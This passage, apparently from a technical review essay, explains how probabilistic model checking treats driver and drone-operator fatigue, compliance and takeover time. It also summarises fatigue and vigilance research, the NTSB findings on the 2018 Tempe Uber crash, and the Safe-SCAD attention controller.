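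This reduction loses much of the psychology. The final chain tracks position, lane, speed, acceleration and time, but has no variable for memory or attention. The 2019 paper attributes its high crash probabilities partly to memory decay and distraction, but in the reduced model these can affect the results only through the lane-change formula and the errors in perceived distance. Fatigue is also absent. A modeller could represent it by increasing the distance errors as the drive goes on, but would need data to decide by how much.

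### Advice that the driver may ignore

To design the assistance system, Eiras and colleagues turned the chain into an MDP in which the system makes the choices. It can suggest that the driver change lanes, carry on or slow down, and it can itself make small corrections to the acceleration and steering. PRISM searches for the best strategy, for example the one with the lowest probability of a crash.

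Drivers do not always take advice, so the model includes a compliance parameter *γ*, between 0 and 1. With probability *γ* the driver follows a suggestion, and otherwise does what he or she would have done anyway. If *p* is the driver's own probability of changing lanes, a suggestion to change lanes raises it to

$$\gamma + (1 - \gamma)\,p$$

The next table uses *p* = 0.3, which is the average driver at a gap of two seconds, and *γ* = 0.1.

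| Suggestion | Changes lanes | Carries on | Slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Change lanes | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Carry on | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Slow down | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

At this level of compliance, advice barely changes what the driver does. The model also keeps *γ* constant, so a driver who has ignored ten suggestions is still equally likely to follow the eleventh, and a series of useless warnings doesn't make the driver more likely to ignore the next one.

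Compliance greatly affects the probability of a crash. Eiras modelled an aggressive driver travelling at 30 metres per second (m/s), 50 metres behind a car travelling at 22 m/s. If the driver always followed suggestions, the probability of a crash fell to zero. With *γ* at 0.1, it was at least 0.294. The probability fell to about 0.21 when the system could adjust the acceleration, and to about 0.14 when the system could also adjust the steering.

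### A crash probability that falls from 0.489 to 0.242

The main result of the 2019 paper is for a two-lane highway 500 metres long. The driver is travelling at 25 m/s in the right lane, 50 metres behind a car moving at a steady 15 m/s. The modelled driver crashes with probability 0.489 without assistance and 0.242 with the optimised system. The paper does not state which value of *γ* produced the second figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from advice and how much from direct control.

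Neither number is a forecast of crashes on real highways. The situation is not very demanding, because the gap closes at 10 m/s and steady braking of 1 m/s² from the start would prevent a collision. Yet if 0.489 applied there, about half the drivers who came up behind a slow car in this way would crash.

The crash figures in Eiras's thesis may be so high because the driver can't brake hard in an emergency. In the code printed in the thesis, the car can slow by at most 2 m/s each second. In one test case, an average driver is travelling at 33 m/s, 35 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the model gives a crash probability of 1. Braking immediately at about 4.6 m/s² would avoid that crash, and an ordinary car on a dry road can brake harder than that.

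The comparison between 0.489 and 0.242 is more useful because both figures are based on the same driver, road and simplifications, so some of the errors affect both and partly cancel. Eiras and colleagues also compared the two designs in 100 randomly chosen scenarios. The median and both quartiles of the crash probability were lower with the system, so the improvement is less likely to depend on one convenient starting position.

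Errors don't always cancel, however. If real drivers brake hard in an emergency, the unassisted driver would do much better than the model predicts, leaving the system less to improve. PRISM also chose the system's actions to give the best result in the model, so some improvement there is expected, and its size is more informative than its direction. Eiras likewise notes, when comparing versions of the system, that those with more actions available could be expected to do better.

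A system designed only to avoid crashes might be annoyingly slow. In a second test, the goal was to finish the 500 metres within 21 seconds without crashing, and the system improved the chances of that too. But the safest strategy may not be the fastest. For a few scenarios, the thesis therefore plots a Pareto curve, which shows the combinations of safety and speed that a single strategy can achieve. Computing one for every scenario would have taken too long.

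Eiras based the lane-change formula and the three driver types on assumptions rather than data. He writes that it is "questionable to what degree" the resulting systems are accurate and useful. The 2019 paper also leaves validation against real driving to future work.

### A drone operator who tires

Neither of these driver models includes fatigue, but *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models it explicitly. (Lu Feng, who led this study, is not the Feng who proposed the autonomy levels for AI agents.) In the study's model, an operator supervises a drone that photographs six locations, or waypoints, on a road network. The drone flies itself and chooses most of the route. The operator points the camera, judges the pictures and picks the next road at three of the waypoints.

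The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues present results for a version in which a fresh operator gets a good picture with probability 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. The model counts the camera tasks the operator has done and, once the count reaches a threshold *T*, multiplies both probabilities by a fatigue factor *f*. After a bad picture, the operator tells the drone to circle, or loiter, and tries again.

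The drone model has 63 states: six waypoints, eight angles of approach to each, and nine points along the roads. Combining it with the operator model gives an MDP in which the drone's route is not fixed. The checker searches for the route with the lowest expected time to cover all six waypoints. Each loiter takes 10 time units, and each flight between neighbouring points takes 60.

The effect of fatigue at a single waypoint can be calculated by hand. A fresh operator succeeds with an average probability of 0.85 across the two workloads. The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by this probability, or about 1.18. With *f* = 0.5, the probability of success falls to 0.425 and the expected number of attempts rises to about 2.35.

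| Fatigue factor *f* | Chance of a good picture | Attempts per waypoint | Loitering time per waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no fatigue) | 0.85 | 1.18 | 11.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 14.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 1.68 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 2.35 | 23.5 |

The last column assumes that every attempt, including the first, takes one loiter. If the first attempt requires no loiter, each time is 10 units shorter and the differences between rows stay the same. An operator who was tired for the whole mission, with *f* = 0.5, would add about 71 time units over six waypoints. That is little more than one extra flight between neighbouring points, so a bad choice of road could easily add as much time as fatigue.

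The threshold also matters, and some of the published results use *T* = 10. If the drone visited each waypoint once, a fresh operator would need more than ten attempts only about 1% of the time, so fatigue would almost never set in. Fatigue matters more when the route revisits waypoints, which can happen because the operator chooses some of the roads.

Feng and colleagues describe their operator model as "hypothetical" and base it on broad trends in research on human performance. One study they cite found that response rates in vigilance tasks began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. If the rate of picture-taking fell by the same proportion, *f* would be between 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.5 would be pessimistic. The model also replaces a gradual decline with a single step.

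The model also assumes that a low workload never makes the operator less accurate than a high one, which is open to question. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that low workload can degrade performance. Low workload may be a bigger problem than high workload for someone who mostly watches and waits.

### Errors that the operator always notices

The operator in this model always recognises a bad picture. Fatigue produces more bad pictures, and so more loitering, but the drone never leaves a waypoint without a good one, so the only harm from fatigue is delay. This is an odd use of the evidence, because Feng and colleagues cite research showing that missed detections, which are errors the person does not notice, increase over time.

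It takes only one more number to allow for unnoticed errors. Let *a* be the chance of a good picture and *q* the chance that the operator recognises a bad one. Assume that the operator never rejects a good picture. The drone then loiters again with probability (1 − *a*)*q* after each attempt, and the chance that it eventually leaves with a bad picture is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-q)}{1-(1-a)\,q}$$

The table applies this to the operators above, with invented values for *q*.

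| Operator | Bad pictures recognised | Attempts per waypoint | Waypoints left with a bad picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (*a* = 0.85) | All | 1.18 | None |
| Tired (*a* = 0.425) | All | 2.35 | None |
| Tired (*a* = 0.425) | 9 in 10 | 2.07 | 12% |
| Tired (*a* = 0.425) | 6 in 10 | 1.53 | 35% |

The mission ends sooner when the tired operator notices less. A designer who looked only at completion time would conclude that the operator in the last row outperformed the one in the second, even though a third of the waypoints have no usable picture. A model of someone overseeing an AI agent would need this extra branch, because approving a harmful action usually causes no delay.

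Feng and colleagues' method can handle this problem because it allows several requirements at once. An analyst could ask for the fastest mission in which the chance of leaving with a bad picture stays below some limit. Finding *q* is harder. Biases unrelated to fatigue may also affect the decision to try again. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes an experiment with a similar task, in which people decide how many times a drone should fly over each of ten junctions. The experiment is designed to study overconfidence and the hot hand fallacy, the belief that a run of successes is likely to continue.

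### Operators whose behaviour is unknown

An operator might redirect the drone because of an event that nobody planned for, so the model has to leave some of the operator's choices without assigned probabilities. Feng and colleagues use a second kind of model for this, a stochastic two-player game. The drone and the operator are the players, and chance still determines anything with a known probability.

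In an ordinary MDP, the checker resolves the open choices either all helpfully or all harmfully. In a game, it can resolve some helpfully and others harmfully, so it looks for the drone's best strategy against the worst possible operator. The journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), uses PRISM along with PRISM-games, an extension for games.

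The resulting guarantee can be very conservative, because a tired operator makes only some of the worst-case operator's bad choices. Analysts can make it less conservative by assigning fixed probabilities to the factors they have data on, such as picture quality.

### Fatigue as a quantity that changes continuously

Modeling fatigue as a step after *T* tasks is easy to check but crude. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), which does not use model checking, models an operator who gathers noisy evidence until it crosses a threshold for one of two answers. Fatigue slows the average rate at which evidence builds up, by an amount chosen to match the reaction times predicted by SAFTE, an established model of fatigue and performance.

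Here fatigue can cause either delay or errors, depending on how much time the design allows, and a single factor *f* cannot capture this. A tired operator who can take as long as necessary reaches the threshold later. If a support system sets a time limit, a tired operator has gathered less evidence when the time runs out and is more likely to be wrong.

Model-checking tools can also work with quantities that change continuously. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) models people and robots together, including variables for human physiology. It uses hybrid automata, which combine distinct modes, such as walking and resting, with quantities that rise or fall at a different rate in each mode. This suits fatigue, which can build up during work and fade during a break.

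Checking such models exhaustively quickly becomes impractical. Lestingi and colleagues used statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations and estimates the probability from the share that satisfy the property. Unlike exhaustive checking, it only samples the possible behaviours, so its estimates have a margin of error. By a standard bound, about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. A margin of 0.001 requires a hundred times as many. This is a drawback for rare failures, because a failure with a probability of one in a million would probably not occur in 18,400 runs.

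### Comparing designs with uncertain numbers

Designers can still use these models to rank alternatives if they check whether the ranking holds when the doubtful numbers change. In Eiras's thesis, suggestions alone bring the crash probability to zero for drivers who always follow advice, so there is no reason to add control of the acceleration and steering. For the aggressive driver who follows advice one time in ten, adding both kinds of control roughly halves the crash probability. The choice between the two designs depends on compliance, so a manufacturer would do well to measure compliance before refining the rest of the model.

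Some tools can find such sensitive parameters systematically. They leave a probability as an unknown and return a formula for the result, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe. The number of attempts in the drone example, 1/(0.85*f*), is a simple formula of this type. A drop in *f* from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.13 attempts per waypoint, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.59, so an error in measuring *f* matters much more for a badly tired operator. For larger models, the formulas can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns, which limits this approach to a handful of unknowns. Newer optimisation methods can search for good values of thousands of parameters, but they do not produce a complete formula.

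Even without a plausible range, the models can give a worst case. Eiras considered a hostile party who gains control of the assistance system and wants the car to crash after the first 100 metres. For the aggressive driver at 30 m/s on a 400-metre road, this attack raised the probability of a crash from 0.39 to 0.53. The increase was not larger because the attacker could use only the system's small corrections and suggestions. Such a bound can help a designer decide how much authority to give the system, but it would not cover, for instance, a driver who had fallen asleep.

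## How well can a driver's fatigue and takeover be predicted?

Researchers can predict fairly well how sleepy a group of people will feel after a night without sleep, and how quickly the average driver takes over in a simulator. Predictions for one person are much less accurate, and there are few measurements of how long drivers take to become inattentive. Probabilistic driver models need those measurements most, because the time drivers take to become inattentive determines how likely they are to be unprepared when a fault occurs. Drivers can also be inattentive without being tired. In 2018, a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, who showed no sign of fatigue, was looking at her phone.

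### Three kinds of fatigue

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of fatigue by their causes. Sleep-related fatigue comes from long hours awake and the time of day. Active fatigue comes from sustained mental effort, such as driving for hours in heavy traffic. Passive fatigue comes from monotonous tasks that demand attention but offer little to do.

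Automation takes work away from the driver, which should reduce active fatigue, but it can make passive fatigue worse. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment in which people monitored a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. The participants' pupils gradually shrank, a sign of falling arousal. They reported more mind-wandering by the end, and their reactions to sounds tended to slow. Automation doesn't change how much sleep a driver needs, but several studies cited by Chong and Baldwin link automation to drowsiness.

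The three kinds can also combine. Small regions of the brain can briefly enter a sleep-like state while the rest stays awake, and this happens more often when a person has been awake for a long time or has used those regions heavily. A driver in this state may still have their eyes open and both hands on the wheel.

Remedies differ too, since sleep cures sleep-related fatigue but not the boredom of a dull drive. In another experiment that Chong and Baldwin cite, drivers began to feel fatigued later when a system turned manual driving into a game with rewards. A behaviour model with a single fatigue score can't represent these differences. In Shaikh and Krishnan's model, for example, difficult terrain always makes the driver more tired, although a driver bored by an empty motorway might be more alert on a winding road.

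### A model of sleepiness

Biomathematical fatigue models predict sleepiness from a person's sleep times and the time of day. According to *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels*, most descend from the two-process model, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. It combines sleep pressure, which builds up during wakefulness and falls during sleep, with the daily rhythm of the body clock. The three-process model adds sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking. Its developers based it on people's ratings of their own sleepiness in sleep-deprivation and other laboratory studies. Airlines now use it to assess crew rosters, according to *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, a memoir by one of the developers.

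The model computes alertness, so a high score means a wide-awake person. During wakefulness, the sleep-pressure component *S* falls from its value at waking, *S*<sub>w</sub>, towards a floor of 2.4:

$$S = 2.4 + (S_w - 2.4)\,e^{-0.0353\,t}$$

Here *t* is the number of hours awake. During sleep, *S* recovers from its value at bedtime, *S*<sub>s</sub>, towards a ceiling of 14.3, with *t* now counting hours asleep:

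$$S = 14.3 - (14.3 - S_s)\,e^{-0.381\,t}$$

The rate 0.381 is the one at which eight hours of sleep raise *S* from 7.96 to 14. A later version of the model makes the recovery linear for most of the night. The body-clock component *C* depends on the hour of the day, *h*, and peaks at 16.8, or 4:48 p.m.:

$$C = 2.5\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(h - 16.8)}{24}\right)$$

Sleep inertia, *W*, subtracts 5.72 points at the moment of waking and then fades:

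$$W = -5.72\,e^{-1.51\,t}$$

Some versions also include a small 12-hour rhythm. Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2014), in *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations*, tested the components on aircrew and estimated how to convert alertness into the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. This scale runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "fighting sleep". With *S* and *C* alone, the conversion is

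$$\text{sleepiness} = 9.83 - 0.46\,(S + C)$$

The table applies these formulas to someone who wakes at 7 a.m. with *S* at 14 and then stays up all night.

| Time | Hours awake | *S* | *C* | Predicted sleepiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | 8 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 11 p.m. | 16 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 a.m. | 20 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 7.1 |
| 5 a.m. | 22 | 7.7 | −2.5 | 7.4 |
| 11 a.m. | 28 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

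At 5 a.m. the person's score is above 7, where 7 means sleepy but not yet struggling to stay awake. By 11 a.m. the person is somewhat less sleepy because of the body clock, despite six more hours without sleep. A behaviour model in which fatigue only rises with time at the wheel would miss this drop.

### Predictions for a group and for one person

Ingre and colleagues collected sleep logs and sleepiness ratings from 136 aircrew through a phone app. Their main analysis used 5,744 ratings that crew members made in their home time zone. After the model accounted for sleep and time of day, a person's ratings still varied around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1.42 points. People's average ratings also differed, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points.

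Together these give a standard deviation of about 1.65 for a single rating by an unknown person. In the example above, the prediction at 11 p.m. is 5.8, but 95% of ratings would fall between about 2.5 and the top of the scale. The model explains only about a quarter of the variance in a person's own ratings. It is therefore more useful for choosing between two rosters than for deciding whether a particular driver is fit to take over tonight.

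Extra information about the person helped only a little. Including whether crew members said they were morning or evening types reduced the error from 1.42 to 1.36. Using sleep times estimated by the model instead of those in the logs raised the error only to 1.46.

Including sleep inertia in the model raised the prediction error to about 1.50. Ingre and colleagues suspect this was because few of the crew had to wake suddenly after too little sleep. Such awakenings could become common if drivers are allowed to nap in automated cars. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which the seat reclined to 45 degrees and some participants were allowed to sleep. When participants had to take over, the car raised the seat and gave them 30 seconds to do so before it stopped. In the three-process model, sleep inertia takes about 28 minutes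 to halve, so almost 99% of it remains after 30 seconds. The model would therefore predict that a driver woken this way is very groggy, but this prediction would depend on the component that fitted the aircrew data worst.

The participants were volunteers, over 90% of them men, who rated how sleepy they felt. These ratings don't measure how likely a driver is to miss something, which is the input a model checker needs. The three-process model also doesn't account for the task, so it predicts the same sleepiness for someone watching an automated car as for someone driving through a city.

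### The vigilance decrement

The task itself also matters, because people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

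An observer may miss more signals because the signals have become harder to tell from the background, or because the observer has become more reluctant to report them. Suppose the background produces an average impression of 0 and a signal an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the observer reports anything above 1. The next table shows two changes that have the same effect on detection.

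| Observer | Signals caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% |
| More reluctant (reports only above 1.5) | 69% | 7% |
| Less sensitive (signals average 1.5) | 69% | 16% |

The last two rows differ only in false alarms, so researchers can't determine which change occurred from a study that records only catches. The distinction matters because better incentives may make an observer less reluctant, whereas lost sensitivity may require rest or a clearer display. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one analysis found both changes, along with more frequent lapses of attention. Later studies using the same approach found consistent evidence only for reluctance and lapses.

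Psychologists also disagree about why performance declines. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource. In their favour, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that people describe vigilance tasks as tiring and stressful, which early underload theories could not explain. Experiments summarised in *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* also found that performance declines more when the task makes demands on working memory. But nobody has clearly identified the resource. Chong and Baldwin note that the brain's energy use hardly changes between rest and a demanding task, so the resource is unlikely to be energy.

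Underload theories hold that watching is so dull that people start responding automatically, and mind-wandering theories add that their thoughts drift to something more rewarding. In an experiment that Chong and Baldwin cite, rewards for good performance kept people engaged for longer, which is hard to explain if a resource had simply run out. Resource-control theory combines the two views, proposing that people have as much attention as before but gradually lose the ability to keep it on the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* supports part of this, since it found that vigilance and executive control declined together.

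The theories suggest different behaviour models. If watching depletes a resource, the model needs a counter for time on watch and a rule for recovery during breaks. If minds wander because the task is too undemanding, the chance of a lapse should also depend on how much the driver has to do. Mackworth's curve isn't enough to choose between these models, because it averages over observers. A steep fall followed by a plateau could mean that everyone drifts in and out of attention, or that some people stop paying attention early while others never do.

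### How quickly drivers take over

Takeover times are easier to measure than lapses of attention because timing can start at the request to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results, whose means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest set had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry, and their takeover times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

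Some of the studies compared two conditions directly. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of none | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
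| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. Another meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, associates alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time across 51 studies. That is far larger than a reduction of 0.58 seconds from two or three seconds, so the benefit of an alert is less certain than either figure alone implies.

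Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, which complicates any model that treats reaction time as a fixed property of the driver. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found mean takeover times of 2.05 seconds when drivers had four seconds to take over and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. The three extra seconds therefore gave drivers only about two more seconds to spare. A model that kept the takeover time at 2.05 seconds would overstate this gain by about half.

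The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for ordinary driving. Most of the studies tested participants more than once, and people respond about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car hasn't asked for help in months has had no such practice. The published means also leave out participants who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, though, and people might respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel less danger. A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, since drivers under pressure sometimes brake or swerve dangerously.

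Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness or the length of the automated drive because many studies did not report them. This is a large gap for a model of a tiring driver. Drivers who have closed their eyes for a while are only a rough substitute for drivers who are drowsy after two hours of monitoring.

### The Tempe crash

The drivers in all these studies knew they were taking part in an experiment. The Tempe driver was doing her job on a road she knew, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

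On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the road where the car later crashed.

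| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects a woman pushing a bicycle across the road |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent |
| 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

The system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made it wait one second before acting in an emergency, partly to give the driver time to intervene. The car struck the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. That margin is narrow, because the average response time in the experiments without a takeover request was 2.4 seconds.

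This was a supervision failure, and a handover model would represent it badly because the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

A fatigue model would not have predicted the crash either. NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The driver had a seven-hour opportunity to sleep and had been on duty for less than three hours. For a well-rested person who woke at 11 a.m., the formulas above predict a sleepiness of 4.9 at 10 p.m., about the middle of the scale. NTSB instead blamed automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system properly because it rarely fails. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the driver had good reason to expect another trip without incident.

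Uber's decisions made the failure more likely. About five months before the crash, the company had removed the second person from its test cars. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A camera recorded the driver's face, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and the emergency braking, and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

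The footage also provides the kind of data that a probabilistic model needs. In just under three minutes before the crash, the driver looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. This rate describes one person on one evening, but a company with a fleet of such cameras could estimate rates for many drivers. Calinescu and colleagues needed such rates for their attention controller, but found that published experiments on driver state contained "little data about the time it takes drivers to become inattentive".

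### What an average hides from a model checker

The best-measured quantity here is the mean takeover time of a prompted, alert driver in a simulator. But crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and distributions with the same mean can have different proportions of slow drivers. The table shows how often a driver would need more than seven seconds to take over under different assumed distributions, all with a mean of 2.7 seconds.

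| Distribution with a mean of 2.7 s | Standard deviation | Slower than 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Single step in a Markov chain (exponential) | 2.7 s | 7.5% |
| Log-normal | 1.5 s | 1.8% |
| Log-normal | 1.0 s | 0.2% |
| Seven equal steps in a Markov chain | 1.0 s | 0.09% |

The first row comes from a continuous-time Markov chain with one "takes over" transition at a rate of 1/2.7 per second. This model also implies that an implausible 31% of drivers take over within one second. Splitting the response into several steps, such as looking up, grasping the wheel and braking, makes the distribution more realistic but adds states. None of the four rows includes drivers who never respond. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't support estimates of crash likelihood and ask researchers to publish every individual takeover time.

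Averaging over people causes a further problem when a design gives the driver several chances to respond. Suppose that drivers miss one alert in ten on average. If each alert is an independent chance, adding a second reduces the probability of missing every alert from 0.1 to 0.01. But one driver in ten may be asleep and miss every alert while the others miss none, in which case the probability stays at 0.1. Both cases have the same average, so a model that uses only the average and treats alerts as independent would predict a tenfold improvement in either case. That could lead a designer to add alerts when the car needs to be able to stop by itself.

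A modeller can avoid this by including different types of driver and fixing the type at the start of each run. If nobody knows how common each type is, the modeller can leave the type as a nondeterministic choice. In this example the checker would then find that the sleeping driver misses both alerts with probability 1.

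## Can a verified controller keep a driver attentive?

Model checkers can help generate a design as well as check one, as they did for Eiras's driver assistance and the drone's routes. The Safe-SCAD project (Safety of Shared Control in Autonomous Driving) used one to design a controller, software that decides when to alert an inattentive driver and when to slow the car. A model checker can compute how much annoyance and risk to expect from any candidate controller. But these figures describe a modelled driver, and the rates at which real drivers lose attention are hard to determine. The controller also can't observe attention directly, so it relies on a neural network to estimate it from the driver's eyes, pulse and skin. The project's papers evaluate the controller on models and recorded data, so they don't establish whether it keeps real drivers attentive.

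### A loop around the driver

Calinescu and colleagues built the system as a loop with four stages:

1. Monitoring: eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks, a smartwatch measures pulse and sweating, and the car supplies its speed and lane position.
2. Analysis: a neural network predicts whether the driver would respond to a takeover request, how quickly and how well. The system combines these predictions with the car's speed and classes the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.
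3. Planning: the controller chooses which alerts to switch on and how fast the car should go.
4. Execution: the car carries out the plan.

An attentive driver could take over in time even at the highest permitted speed. If the driver is inattentive and doesn't recover within a set time, the car must stop by itself. A UK government consultation proposed a limit of 15 seconds. The semi-attentive level gives the controller a chance to act before the driver becomes inattentive.

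The controller activates when the driver's level of attentiveness changes. It also activates at timed intervals while the driver is less than attentive, so it can try something else if the first alert hasn't worked. Once the driver is attentive again, the controller switches off the alerts and returns to normal speed.

### 280 trillion controllers

The project's first example has two alerts and two speeds, which give eight possible settings. The controller's choice can depend on the driver's level and on the current setting, so it can add a sound when a light has failed. It has to choose at two levels, semi-attentive and inattentive, and under any of eight current settings. That makes 16 situations with eight options each, and the number of possible controllers is

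$$8^{16} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{14}$$

At one controller per millisecond, checking them all would take about 8,900 years.

Each controller, combined with the driver, forms a continuous-time Markov chain. The checker computes three expected totals for a drive of length *T*. In PRISM's notation, the query for the first is:

`R{"nuisance"}=? [ C<=T ]`

`R` stands for "reward", the term for any quantity that accumulates, even an unwelcome one, and `C<=T` means the total up to time *T*. Nuisance depends on which alerts are on, progress on speed, and risk on both speed and the driver's level of attention.

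Calinescu and colleagues searched the possible controllers with EvoChecker, a tool that starts with a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make new ones. A probabilistic model checker called Storm computed the three totals for each candidate. For a four-hour drive, the search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer. With a population of 7,000 and 1,000 iterations, it tried at most about seven million controllers, or one in 40 million of those possible. The totals for each candidate are precise, but the search may have missed a better controller.

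Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from repeated trials, is another way to find a controller. Uğurlu (2021) applied it to an MDP of a sleepy driver in *Reinforcement Learning for Switching Control of Semi-automated Vehicles with Driver Fatigue*. Some results were better than expected and others worse. EvoChecker also uses trial and error, but it calculates each candidate's expected totals instead of estimating them from sample runs.

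### Choosing from a Pareto front

The search returns a set of controllers close to the Pareto front. A controller is on the front if no other controller improves one of the three totals without making another worse.

The following example is invented. A driver loses attention after ten minutes on average, and recovers after five minutes unaided, one minute with a warning light or 30 seconds with a buzzer. If the driver loses attention at rate *a* and recovers at rate *r*, the long-run share of time spent inattentive is

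$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

With the light, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 22 minutes of a four-hour drive. Each inattentive minute adds one unit of risk at 60 km/h and half a unit at 40 km/h. The light adds one unit of nuisance per minute and the buzzer adds three.

| Response to inattention | Nuisance | Risk | Distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80.0 | 240 |
| Slow down | 0 | 40.0 | 213 |
| Light | 21.8 | 21.8 | 240 |
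| Light and slow down | 21.8 | 10.9 | 233 |
| Buzzer | 34.3 | 11.4 | 240 |
| Buzzer and light | 45.7 | 11.4 | 240 |

The last row assumes that adding the light to the buzzer doesn't speed up recovery. The designer can discard that option, because the buzzer alone is just as safe and fast, and less annoying. The other five options are on the front. Choosing among them means deciding how much annoyance or delay a reduction in risk is worth, which the checker can't do. The designer also chooses the units of risk, so a total of 11.4 is not a probability of a crash.

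Some errors in the rates matter more than others. If the driver loses attention twice as often, the nuisance and risk of the options with alerts nearly double, but the same five options stay on the front. If drivers get used to the buzzer and it works no faster than the light, its nuisance rises to 65 and its risk to 21.8. The light alone is then as safe and much less annoying, so the buzzer drops off the front. A manufacturer choosing between alerts should therefore measure how well each one works after months of use.

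Calinescu and colleagues' model needs a rate for each change in the driver's attentiveness level under each setting. Three levels allow six possible changes, so eight settings require up to 48 rates. The researchers suggest estimating these from published studies, controlled experiments or recordings of drivers using the system, but they report no measurements of their own. Recordings could also be used to fit a controller to one driver, and a new controller could be generated whenever that driver's rates change significantly.

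### Reading attention from eyes and pulse

The neural network in the analysis stage is DeepTake. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) trained it on recordings of 20 people aged 18 to 30 in a simple driving simulator with a game steering wheel and a 30-inch monitor. While the car drove itself, the participants talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic. The network used data from the ten seconds before each takeover event, along with a questionnaire about workload and stress. The table compares DeepTake's accuracy with that of the best of six other machine-learning methods.

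| Prediction | Categories | DeepTake | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver responds | 2 | 96% | 92% |
| Takeover time | 3 | 93% | 73% |
| Takeover quality | 3 | 83% | 82% |

The three categories of takeover time are under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and over 6.1 seconds. When Pakdamanian and colleagues used five categories instead, accuracy fell to 77%. Takeover quality depended on how far the car moved sideways as the driver steered around an obstacle.

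The study's roughly two million observations come from 765 takeover events involving 17 people, after the researchers excluded three participants with missing data. Each event contributes 2,560 samples from a single ten-second period. Pakdamanian and colleagues kept each participant's data in one group during cross-validation, so the network was not tested on people whose data it had been trained on. Even so, 17 young people are too few to establish how well it would perform on drivers in general.

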